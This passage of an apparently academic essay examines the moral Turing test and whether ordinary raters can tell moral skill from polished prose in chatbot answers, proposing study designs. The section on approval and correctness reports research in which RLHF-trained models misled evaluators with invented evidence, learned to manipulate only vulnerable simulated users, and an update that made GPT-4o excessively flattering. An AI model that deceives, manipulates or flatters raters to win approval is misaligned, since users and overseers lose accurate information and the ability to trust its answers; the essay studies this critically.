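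Autonomy is even harder to judge from answers. Turing faced a similar problem with free will. In the nineteenth century, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He admitted that some of these surprises proved nothing, because he had been careless in working out what the machine would do. But if a machine, after being taught, did something interesting that its teacher had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, much as we would say of a pupil.

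Proudfoot takes this to mean that, for Turing, whether a machine acts freely depends partly on how its teacher responds to it. This standard is generous, but someone rating ready-made answers still can't apply it. Suppose a chatbot points out that the uncle has turned down another laptop because of the promise. A teacher who knew what the chatbot had learned might rightly be surprised, but a rater can't tell whether the chatbot had already seen the point in many similar discussions.

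### Proudfoot's reply and Bohn's rejoinder

Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024, in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. Antipov cites the reply for the problem of false positives, in which a machine might pass because its programmer was cunning or the judge was gullible. Bohn claims that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally, so any machine that passes without acting morally counts against the claim, while machines that wrongly fail do not.

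Bohn calls the test good, which may mean only that it is reliable. Suppose 100 chatbots take the test and ten of them really act morally, of which eight pass. If nine of the other 90 also pass, just under half of the 17 that pass really act morally. Now suppose programmers learn what judges like, and 45 of the 90 pass. Only eight of the 53 that pass, about 15 per cent, then really act morally, although the test hasn't changed. A pass is weaker evidence when machines can more easily pass without acting morally, and companies that train models on people's approval of their answers may be making that easier.

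The same objection threatens Turing's own test, at least as most people read it. Proudfoot (2020) notes that an interrogator may be fooled because he is gullible or the programmer is lucky, so his mistake doesn't prove that the machine behaves like a person. She thinks Turing can avoid the objection because he treated intelligence as partly a matter of how we respond. Colour is the usual comparison. If a tomato looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary daylight, it would be odd to say they were all wrong about its colour. On this view, a machine that appears intelligent to an average interrogator under the right conditions isn't a false positive.

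A defender of the moral test could make the same reply, but moral agency seems less like colour. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) argues that the analogy fails because we have essential criteria for moral agency but not for thinking, and calls the test's understanding of moral agency "bizarre". This overstates how much philosophers agree, since Kantians and utilitarians would list different criteria. Still, responsibility is plausibly one of them, and people can appear responsible without being so. Suppose the man with the trust fund follows GPT-4's advice and his marriage ends. GPT-4 could write his spouse a moving apology, but that wouldn't help the spouse work out whether it makes sense to blame GPT-4.

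Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). According to Antipov, who cites this reply, the test is meant to detect artificial morality, not natural morality. Antipov describes artificial morality as human morality reduced to code, with moral rules written in a formal language and principles turned into procedures.

This would make the cunning programmer less of a problem, because someone has to program an artificial morality and doing it skilfully would no longer be cheating. The gullible judge would still be a problem, because the programmer may have got a rule wrong without the judge noticing. The narrower claim also gives up much of what made the original one interesting. If artificial morality differs from ours, passing the test doesn't show that a machine deserves praise or blame as a person does. Antipov concludes that the test can demonstrate that a system is ethically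 safe but can't prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense. Even the claim about safety seems too strong, since a conversation covers only the situations the judge thinks to raise.

### What a pass would mean on each reading of Turing's test

How much a pass proves also depends on which of the three readings of Turing's game one carries over to morality.

| Reading | What it implies about a machine that passes a moral version |
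|---|---|
| Behaviourist | It is a moral agent, because behaving like one is all there is to being one |
| Inductive | It probably has inner processes like those behind a moral agent's behaviour |
| Response-dependent | It is a moral agent because, under the right conditions, people respond to it as one |

Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances* that people routinely read Turing's test as behaviourist. Proudfoot objects that this reading doesn't explain the design of the game. A behaviourist could set the machine problems without a human rival or any pretence, and would score the machine's behaviour instead of the interrogator's mistakes.

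The best-known objection to a behaviourist test comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine with a stored list of sensible replies to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly without understanding anything. Proudfoot answers that Turing was interested in real machines, and nobody could build this one. A rough calculation supports her claim that it couldn't be built. If a judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

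That answer works only if the judge is free to ask questions. A list covering the ten scenarios Aharoni and colleagues used would need only ten entries, which one person could easily write. On a behaviourist reading, then, a pass is impressive because the judge can ask further questions, and a fixed set of answers doesn't allow that.

The inductive reading probably isn't what Turing intended. In a 1952 radio discussion, his colleague Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise how the machine reached its answers. Turing agreed. But people can use a test for a purpose its inventor did not have, and this reading is compatible with Arnold and Scheutz's proposal, because someone who treats answers as evidence of what happens inside a machine should welcome a chance to look inside.

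In Proudfoot's statement of the third reading, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. By analogy, a computer would be a moral agent if it appeared to be one to an average judge under similar conditions. Fixing the judge and the conditions partly answers the objection that a machine would gain or lose its status as a moral agent with each new audience, because the judgments of a few easily impressed people would no longer count.

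Relying on the average judge doesn't help when that judge is wrong. In a society that kept slaves, an average judge might have thought a machine that defended slavery more sensible than one that condemned it, and might have denied that an enslaved person was a full moral agent. Philosophers who think goodness depends on our responses often appeal to ideal judges for this reason. But someone would then have to say who the ideal judges are, which is much like deciding what good moral judgment is.

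The third reading is also in tension with verification. Turing wrote that when we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. Arnold and Scheutz want machines that people can explain and predict. When people can see their hospital robot's medicine rule, the robot would look least like a thinking agent by Turing's account and most deserving of trust by theirs. The two judgements are compatible. People trust a lift because engineers can predict its behaviour, though nobody takes it for a moral agent.

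### Fixed answers and open questioning

The experiments with GPT-4 and related models do little to settle this dispute. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 failed the moral Turing test, but Bohn doesn't count failure as evidence that a machine cannot act morally. GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but participants read ready-made answers and couldn't ask questions, so Bohn could accept the results and still say that it had not passed the test he defends.

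Garcia and colleagues came closer to a design Turing described in 1952, in which a jury questions a single hidden player. Their participants saw answers one at a time. Proudfoot reports that Turing anticipated that jurors might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Garcia and colleagues paid participants for each correct guess, which should discourage this. But their participants, too, read stored answers, while Turing's jurors could ask whatever they liked.

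The comparative test has another drawback as a test of agency. A cruel person would lose to a kind one but would still be a moral agent. If losing doesn't show that someone lacks agency, it is hard to see why winning should show that a machine has it. The test makes more sense as a measure of perceived quality.

The experiments are more useful for assessing whether judges are gullible, since many participants in the Wharton study read quickly enough to miss gaps in a reply. This doesn't prove that GPT-4's ratings were false positives, but it gives Proudfoot's objection some empirical support.

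Someone who only wants good moral advice from a chatbot doesn't need to know whether it is a moral agent. People consult a medical handbook without supposing that it cares about them, because others have checked its contents. A chatbot's advice could be useful in the same way, provided that somebody can tell whether the advice is sound.

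## Can ordinary raters recognise moral skill?

Ordinary people can often recognise a good moral point when they read one. They are worse at noticing what an answer leaves out, and they can learn little from a single paragraph about whether its author would answer the next question as well. Experiments on tasks with known answers suggest that raters can come to approve of answers more without the answers becoming more correct, although critics dispute the best-known result.

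### The credentials problem

Someone who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car, but it is hard to find a similar test for moral advice. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* discusses an argument about this difficulty by the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who calls it the credentials problem. A moral expert is someone who reliably gives correct moral advice. To recognise one, an advice-seeker has to know which advice is correct, but anyone who knows that doesn't need an expert. Asking the expert for reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones also takes moral knowledge.

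Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if only its own experts can identify expertise in it. Many difficult fields are not islands. Few people can judge a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Morality seems to have no such link to a field that outsiders can test.

In a passage that Nguyen quotes, the philosopher Sarah McGrath writes that ethics has "no analogue to an eye exam" to show whose moral vision is faulty. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she infers that we should treat other people as our equals on moral questions and give their opinions as much weight as our own. Ben Sherman argues in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that this goes too far, because people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably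 think themselves less likely to be wrong than their opponents. But his argument concerns particular issues, and researchers couldn't use it as a general test of raters' moral judgement.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) explains why disagreement casts more doubt on expertise in ethics than in science. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Physicists with rival theories can still agree on what an instrument shows. In ethics, verdicts on particular cases serve as the observations, and people often disagree about those verdicts. The man with the secret trust fund can't test his advisers by whether they give the right verdict on telling his spouse, since that verdict is what he wants to find out.

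The problem is much less serious in easy cases. Cholbi points out that almost everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favour of keeping promises, so an expert must know considerably more. By this standard, raters who correctly judge an explanation of why armed robbery is wrong have not shown that they can recognise moral expertise.

### Raters are not complete novices

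Nguyen thinks the credentials problem is insoluble only for a complete moral novice, and that hardly anyone is one. Trained musicians often ask other musicians for advice, because they know enough to choose an adviser and still have something to learn. People do the same with moral questions. In one of Nguyen's examples, someone who knows he can be racially insensitive asks a friend about a Halloween costume, and the friend thinks it is offensive. He can't see the problem, but he wears something else because the friend has shown good judgment on other moral matters.

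Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lowers the requirement further. Someone who wants advice only needs an adviser who is right about the question at hand, not one who is always right, and Hills suggests that such a person may not be so difficult to find. Similarly, a rater can recognise a good answer without knowing how its author would handle other questions. The rating is then evidence about the answer, and showing that the author is morally competent takes further evidence.

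This optimism has a limit, because people choose advisers using the judgment they already have. In Nguyen's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick an adviser who makes his views worse, and those views will then guide his next choice of adviser. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that careful, sincere people can get caught in one. A panel of raters has the same weakness, so it is less likely to recognise good answers on questions where its members need help than on questions where they already judge well.

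### What can a rater check in one paragraph?

The friend who advised against the costume had a track record. Nguyen reports that the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers track records the most promising way for a novice to assess an expert. A rater in a blind comparison has no track record to check, because they read one paragraph by an unknown author and never learn what happened to anyone who followed the advice. Even the outcome would be an imperfect guide. If the man with the trust fund tells his spouse the truth and the marriage ends, telling the truth may still have been right.

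Consistency is easier to test, because it doesn't require an agreed answer. If an adviser approves of an act on Monday and condemns the same act on Tuesday, one of the verdicts is wrong. A consistency test can expose a bad adviser, but passing it doesn't show that an adviser is good, since a bigot may apply a cruel principle consistently. A rater who sees only one paragraph can look only for contradictions within it.

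People also learn about an adviser by arguing with them. Nguyen also gives the example of an academic adviser who constantly challenges his opinions with new arguments. After thinking them over, he usually finds them better than his own, so he uses his own judgment to discover that the adviser is more expert than he is. But this takes many conversations, and a single paragraph can answer only the objections its author chose. Goldman also warns that having a reply to everything is an unreliable sign of expertise, because some people are just good at debating. This warning applies even more to a language model, whose training data contain replies to most familiar objections.

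Agreement among competent judges would be good evidence, but someone would first have to identify them, which is the original problem. Researchers can instead ask many ordinary people. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when the majority is likely to be right. Suppose 101 raters each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two answers, and they make mistakes independently. The majority will then choose the better answer about 98 per cent of the time. If each rater has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will choose the worse answer equally often. A large panel therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members share, so recruiting more raters won't help if polished wording misleads most of them in the same direction.

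Raters who can't use any of these checks may fall back on how intelligent the author seems. Nguyen cites the philosopher Julia Driver's observation that seeming intelligent is not closely related to moral expertise. This is a problem for the comparison with the students, because GPT-4's largest lead over them was in ratings of intelligence.

### Can skilled people explain what they do?

Raters who see only an explanation can recognise moral skill only if that skill shows in explanations. Philosophers who compare virtue to practical skills, such as carpentry or sailing, disagree about whether it does.

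Julia Annas thinks that a skilled person can explain what they are doing and why. An apprentice electrician who memorises where the wires go in one house won't know how to wire the next. To become skilled, the apprentice has to learn why the wires go there, and can then explain it to someone else. Annas thinks people learn to be honest or brave in much the same way, first by copying others and then by gradually coming to understand the reasons. *Practical Expertise* (Annas, 2012) argues that people develop and use expertise differently from a mere routine, even though skilled people often act without pausing to think, which can make their skill look like habit.

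The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, held nearly the opposite view. In their five-stage account of skill, a novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert just sees what the situation requires and responds. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan had about five seconds for each move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, and he can't have been reasoning his way through many of those moves. According to the brothers, experts who have to state their rules tend to fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so their explanations may describe a cruder skill than the one they have.

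They applied this to ethics and criticised Kohlberg, whose stages rank people by the principles they can state. On their view, a morally mature person may respond well to a friend in trouble but have little to say about why.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes such a person. Julie is honest and kind, and in every situation she notices what matters and does the right thing. When asked why, she shrugs and says it was just the right thing to do. It would be strange to say that Julie doesn't understand morality. Cullity, in *Stupid Goodness*, agrees that people can respond admirably to reasons they can't put into words, but he thinks this kind of goodness has limits. One limit is that Julie, as an adviser, could set a good example but couldn't tell the laptop's owner which features of the situation should settle the matter.

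Psychological research doesn't fully support either Annas's or the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise, as Stichter argues in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*. Experts do much of their work automatically, by recognising what kind of situation they are in, but they also think deliberately. Kaplan's quick games are consistent with this, since a chess master with an hour to spare will also calculate.

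### What a good explanation would prove

If Annas is right, a good explanation is a sign of skill, and someone who can't give one probably still has something to learn. But her account is about people, who usually become able to explain a skill by practising it. A language model can produce the explanation without having practised anything, just as someone who has read a lot about sailing may explain it well but sail badly.

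On the Dreyfus brothers' view, a good explanation is much weaker evidence of moral skill, because a beginner with a textbook could write one and an expert might write a poor one. The student who clumsily explained why the robbery was wrong could then be at least as good a moral judge as someone who explained it elegantly, and comparing their written explanations would be a bad way to tell who judges better.

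Hills gives the most precise account of what to look for. She holds that understanding why something is right or wrong consists of several abilities. Suppose the laptop's owner should keep the promise because the uncle is relying on it. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can work out the verdict from the reason, and supply the reason when given the verdict. They can also do both in similar cases. For example, if the uncle had sold his old laptop instead of turning down another one, they could see that he was still relying on the promise.

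One paragraph about the laptop shows at most that its author can explain this verdict. It doesn't test the abilities that involve new cases. So on Hills's view, the author could have very little understanding even if the explanation is good and rated highly.

Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle, which people can rarely learn just from being told. Someone who reads a chatbot's excellent explanation may therefore learn the right verdict and the right reason for it, but be no better prepared for the next dilemma.

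Sliwa objects that this account of understanding is too narrow, and Julie's case is a good reason to agree. It shows that people can have moral skill without being able to explain it, but gives no reason to think that everyone who can explain a verdict has the skill. Language models can usually produce an explanation, so Hills's new cases are a more useful test for them.

### Approval and correctness on checkable tasks

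In fields with known answers, researchers can measure how often people approve of wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this before and after training models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the second.

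The researchers used two small models that are now dated. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. They trained the first model once on people's judgments of similar arguments and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They did not have enough human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the second model when its programs passed two simple tests, which resembled people's checks in a pilot study.

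Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which version of a model had produced the work, and both earned more for correct judgments. The table shows what changed after training. The last column covers only the tasks that both versions of a model got wrong.

| Task and feedback | Rise in approval | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers they approved |
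|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. In the programming task, approval and mistakes rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to programs that did not work.

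The reading model's arguments show how this happened. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer. It also made up more convincing evidence, and one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. Evaluators used their full three minutes both times, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models answered correctly more often and misled people far less often. This suggests that the feedback caused the problem, not the training method.

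However, these results may not be reliable. In 2025, Micah Carroll and two colleagues examined the study's code and reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, which Carroll had helped to show in another experiment.

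In that experiment, published in late 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify them, manipulate only them and treat the others normally. Another language model played the users, so the experiment shows what such training can reward, but not how real people would respond.

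In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial before the release had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results.

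More persuasive models don't always leave people worse informed. In another 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models debate opposite answers to the same kind of reading question. The judges could see only the parts of the passage that the models quoted. People who read the debates picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people without any help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, probably because each debater could point out the other's mistakes. Raters who read a single moral explanation have no opposing debater to point out its mistakes.

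### How far this applies to ethics

The chatbots that people consult about moral questions get the same kind of training. If raters like a confident tone or an orderly argument, a model can learn to supply it when answering moral questions as well as questions about a reading passage. Many raters in the Wharton study were as hurried as Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and other moral raters may be too.

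Raters of moral explanations may be harder to mislead than the reading evaluators, who had to check arguments against a passage of several thousand words, too long to read properly in three minutes. Someone judging an explanation of why a robbery was wrong has the whole story in a few sentences, so the model has fewer opportunities to invent facts. A letter to "The Ethicist" falls between the two, because it is short enough to read but long enough for a hurried rater to forget a detail.

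The greater difficulty is that nobody can fill in the last two columns of the table for ethics, except in cases so easy that everyone agrees. If people approve of a new model's moral advice more often than its predecessor's, the advice may be better or only more appealing, and we can't tell which from the experiments on reading and programming. Those experiments do show that a rise in approval is not enough to establish an improvement, even when the raters are trying to get the answer right.

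### When a preference is good evidence

Ratings deserve some weight, because any assessment of a moral answer ultimately relies on somebody's judgment, including assessments by philosophers who distrust ordinary raters. If careful people still prefer an answer after hearing the case against it, and can defend their reasons, that is some evidence that the answer is good. Anyone who rejects this evidence should be able to say what the raters have missed. Careful approval is stronger evidence if goodness depends on how ideal judges would respond, though a quick choice between two paragraphs is far from ideal judgment.

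Recognising a good answer is also easier than the credentials problem suggests. People can often see that a point matters even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Nguyen describes a friend who points out details in works of art that he has overlooked, and he can then see for himself that they are important. Likewise, a rater who had never considered that the uncle turned down another laptop can see at once why it matters when an answer mentions it. The rater then has a good reason to prefer that answer, even without expert knowledge.

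Omissions are harder to recognise because nothing in the text points to them. GPT-4's reply to the man with the trust fund never mentions the job he invented. A rater who had forgotten the job would find the reply complete, and could sincerely defend preferring it for its kindness and good sense. Another rater who remembered the job could change the first one's mind with a single question, but in the blind comparisons each rater chose alone.

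## What kind of study could tell skill from articulacy?

To test whether ratings depend on the reasoning or the wording, researchers could put good moral arguments into clumsy prose and bad ones into elegant prose, then compare how people rate them. To find out whether a model has moral skill, they would also have to test abilities that don't depend on writing well, such as noticing an important fact that nobody has pointed out. Several evaluations already do part of this. In one of them, models did worse relative to ordinary people at noticing what mattered than at explaining why it mattered.

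### Four versions of one answer

For the letter from the man with the secret trust fund, researchers could show raters two arguments for telling his spouse. One is the sound argument that he invented a job, so his spouse has believed something false about his life for 15 years. The other is GPT-4's unsound argument about a safety net, which overlooks his repeated assurances that his income was secure. Both arguments lead to the same verdict, so raters can't prefer one simply because they like its conclusion.

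The researchers then write each argument in a plain and a polished style.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Tell your spouse. You made up a job, and your spouse has believed it for 15 years." | "I would encourage you to tell your spouse the truth. For 15 years, your spouse has believed in a career that you invented." |
| Unsound | "Tell your spouse. With a safety net, your spouse might not have worked so hard." | "I would encourage you to tell your spouse the truth. With a safety net, all those long hours might never have seemed necessary." |

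Real versions would be longer, and all four would be about the same length. Each rater reads the letter and one version, then rates that version from 1 to 7. Raters see only one version because anyone who saw two would notice what had changed. The next table uses invented numbers to show three possible sets of average ratings.

| Version | Raters follow soundness | Raters follow style | Polish hides the flaw |
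|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, polished | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Sound, plain | 5.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Unsound, polished | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Unsound, plain | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Effect of soundness | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Effect of style | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |

The effect of soundness is the average rating of the two sound versions minus the average of the two unsound ones. When raters follow soundness, this is 5.4 − 3.2 = 2.2 points. The effect of style is the average of the polished versions minus the average of the plain ones, here 4.5 − 4.1 = 0.4 points. The interaction is the effect of soundness in polished answers minus its effect in plain ones. Soundness adds 2.2 points in both styles, so the interaction is zero.

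A large effect of soundness and a small effect of style would support the view that raters recognise good reasoning, and the reverse would support the style explanation. In the last column the two effects are equal on average, but raters take two points off the bad argument when the prose is plain and only 0.6 when it is polished. Language models nearly always write polished prose, so 0.6 is the better guide to how well raters would detect a model's bad arguments.

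The interaction could also go the other way, with polish raising the ratings of sound answers more than those of unsound ones, because clear writing can help people follow a good argument. In that case, articulacy would be helping raters recognise skill.

The most informative comparison is between the unsound polished answer and the sound plain one. The polished answer scores 1.8 points lower if raters judge by soundness, 1.6 points higher if they judge by style, and the same if polish keeps them from noticing the flaw. Since a tie counts as a pass, a machine that wrote such answers would pass the comparative moral Turing test in two of these three cases against a sensible person who writes clumsily.

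The study needs more than one letter, because raters may have a special reason to like or dislike a particular argument. Suppose the effect of soundness varies by about one point from letter to letter. With ten letters, an average effect of 0.6 points would have a margin of error of about 0.6, so it might be due to chance. With 40 letters, the margin would be about 0.3. Measuring the interaction equally precisely takes roughly four times as many ratings, because it subtracts one difference from another rather than averaging the two.

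The hardest part is changing the style without changing the argument. Kilov and colleagues did not control for style when they compared models with philosophers and ordinary people, but they suggest having language models rephrase human answers, or the reverse. Other readers could then list the claims in each version, and the researchers would discard any pair whose lists differed. A word like "invented" is part of the moral point, so it needs an equivalent in both styles. Researchers could also rewrite GPT-4's ten existing answers in the students' style, and the students' answers in GPT-4's, to see whether the answers in GPT-4's style were still rated higher.

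Researchers would also need to make sure that people rather than chatbots did the rating. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that between 30 and 90 per cent of online survey responses may be compromised. If raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, their ratings don't measure human judgment, so a supervised room would be safer than an online panel.

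### Who decides which arguments are sound?

Experts in ethics would have to decide, preferably before anyone writes the four versions. If they read each argument as a bare list of claims, its style can't sway them. They will still disagree, and a majority vote doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose three experts consider the promise to sell the laptop to the uncle. Alice thinks the uncle is relying on the promise and that his reliance outweighs the $100, so she would keep the promise. Bob agrees that the uncle is relying on it but thinks the money matters more. Carol thinks such reliance would outweigh the money but doubts that the uncle is relying on the promise. A majority accepts each premise of Alice's argument, but Bob and Carol both reject her conclusion.

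In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of research on models' moral competence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that pooled judgments can be inconsistent in this way. They would rather ask whether an adviser is reasonable. A reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, offers adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. Two experts who disagree about the promise could still agree that both answers meet this standard.

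The unsound arguments in the four-version experiment are safest if they contain a fault that experts of any school would recognize, such as a contradiction or a misread fact. A Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that the safety-net argument rests on a misreading of the letter. But raters could catch such faults through careful reading alone, and moral competence also involves weighing one consideration against another. For arguments about how to weigh considerations, researchers could record the share of experts who find each argument acceptable, then test whether raters' scores rise with that share. If half the experts accepted an argument, researchers would count it as disputed and wouldn't treat raters who liked it as mistaken.

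### Tests that go beyond one answer

The four-version experiment tests how well raters recognise sound arguments. Even if they do this well, a model might produce a sound argument about one letter because its training data contained something similar, so other tests are needed to find out what the model can do.

Follow-up questions provide the new cases that Hills's account of understanding requires. Someone could ask, for example, whether the man should still confess if his spouse had discovered the trust fund years ago and said nothing.

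Objections are harder to test with, because many models agree with their users too readily. A fair test would therefore mix good objections with bad ones. For example, learning that the uncle has just bought another laptop is a good reason to reconsider the promise, but being told without argument that promises to relatives don't count is not. A model that changed its verdict after eight of ten good objections and seven of ten bad ones would mostly be giving way to pressure, while one that changed it after eight good ones and one bad one would be responding to reasons.

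Researchers can avoid judging prose by giving a model pairs of cases that differ in a single fact and recording only its verdicts. In some pairs the fact should be morally irrelevant, because otherwise a model whose verdicts change at random would look sensitive to moral differences. In a roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in Nature in 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant facts. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it is part of planning a surprise party, and is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

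Haas and colleagues also call for new questions designed to expose a model that is guessing what people want to hear. Models have already seen most existing test questions, along with commentary on the answers. The researchers want each question asked in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that talk of "moral expertise" assumes an ability that there are no tests for yet. May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

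Some cases should bury the important fact among irrelevant details, to test whether the model identifies it. In others, the right response should be to ask a question or withhold a verdict. For example, if someone asks whether to report a colleague for taking money from the till, a good adviser would first find out whether the colleague had permission. The study should pair each of these cases with a version that includes the missing fact. Otherwise, a model could get full marks by asking a question every time.

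### How researchers have tested models so far

Snoswell and colleagues looked for these features in 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025. They found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, and that nearly all of those cases made the morally important facts obvious. The table shows how many papers tested each ability or used each method.

| What the paper tested or used | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
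| Verdicts | 68 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Weighing what matters in a case | 23 |
| A moral Turing test | 7 |
| Recognising when more information is needed | 3 |
| Whether the justification really grounded the verdict | 0 |

Few papers tested whether models ask for information. Snoswell and colleagues suggest this is because most tests allow only one response to a fixed scenario, so the model has no chance to ask and then continue.

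All three also worked on the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, which was meant to fill some of these gaps. Its two sets of scenarios illustrate what it means to make the important facts obvious. In one of the published scenarios, a technology reviewer finds a product "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must decide whether to criticise it publicly, which might damage the company's reputation, or keep quiet to preserve her relationship with the company. The scenario already includes both options and the main reason for each.

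In one of the new scenarios, Ethan visits a home to check whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The text mentions the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height, along with three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, and floors covered with boxes and bags. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The reader has to realise, without being told, that the children may be neglected and that the cat is no longer the main concern.

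The table shows how many of the six models differed significantly from ordinary people on each skill.

| Skill | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out the important facts | 4 better | 3 worse |
| Weighing them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | no difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 better | no difference |
| Identifying further information that would help | 4 better | 1 better |

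On the new scenarios, the models fell behind people only in finding and weighing the facts, and explained the facts they had chosen just as well. One would expect this pattern from a writer who is more articulate than perceptive, and a single overall rating would have hidden it. The format also left less room for eloquence than an essay would, because each answer listed up to five facts, divided 100 points among them by importance, and gave a reason for each.

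The evidence still has weaknesses. Ordinary people judged the answers, and they agreed with each other only somewhat more than chance would predict. On average, 73 per cent of them sided with the majority on each comparison, while tossing coins would give about 64 per cent with eight or nine raters. GPT-4o helped to rewrite the new scenarios and was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage. The last skill in the table was also easier to show because the researchers asked directly what further information would be relevant. A model can answer that question well and still fail to ask for more information when a user wants a verdict.

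### A more favourable result for newer models

In July 2026, Kilov and colleagues published a larger test called MORPH-1K. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short moral cases, covering concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty in settings from family life to public institutions. The researchers then added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an unrelated chat history. Eight models listed the morally important facts with and without these additions. The additions often changed how many facts a model listed, but the lists remained close in meaning.

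The researchers measured closeness with software that turns each text into a series of numbers and compares the numbers. This avoids using one model to judge whether another has identified what matters, when nobody knows whether the judge can identify it. However, the method tests only whether an answer is stable, so a model that misses the same fact in both versions gets a good score.

The researchers cite earlier comparisons with people, including those by Aharoni, Dillion and their colleagues, to argue that the models pick out the right facts in the first place, but those comparisons rest on the ratings whose meaning is in doubt. The software can also miss moral differences. Zhu and Lazar, who used a similar measure, warn that two texts can get a high similarity score and still differ in detail. For example, "the uncle is relying on the promise" and "the uncle is no longer relying on the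 promise" share most of their words but support different advice.

The new result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2025 one, because the researchers preferred cases with clear moral language for MORPH-1K, whereas in 2025 they had tried to remove it. A model could easily find "betrayed" in a paragraph full of irrelevant detail and still overlook the thin children in Ethan's scenario. A model whose list stays the same may also still change its verdict. According to Zhu and Lazar, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which supplied the emotional stories, found that irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30 per cent.

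### Marking answers against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* is the largest attempt to mark the reasoning itself. It has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (a serious fault). Suppose an answer meets a criterion worth 3 points, misses one worth 2 and avoids a fault weighted −3. It earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent.

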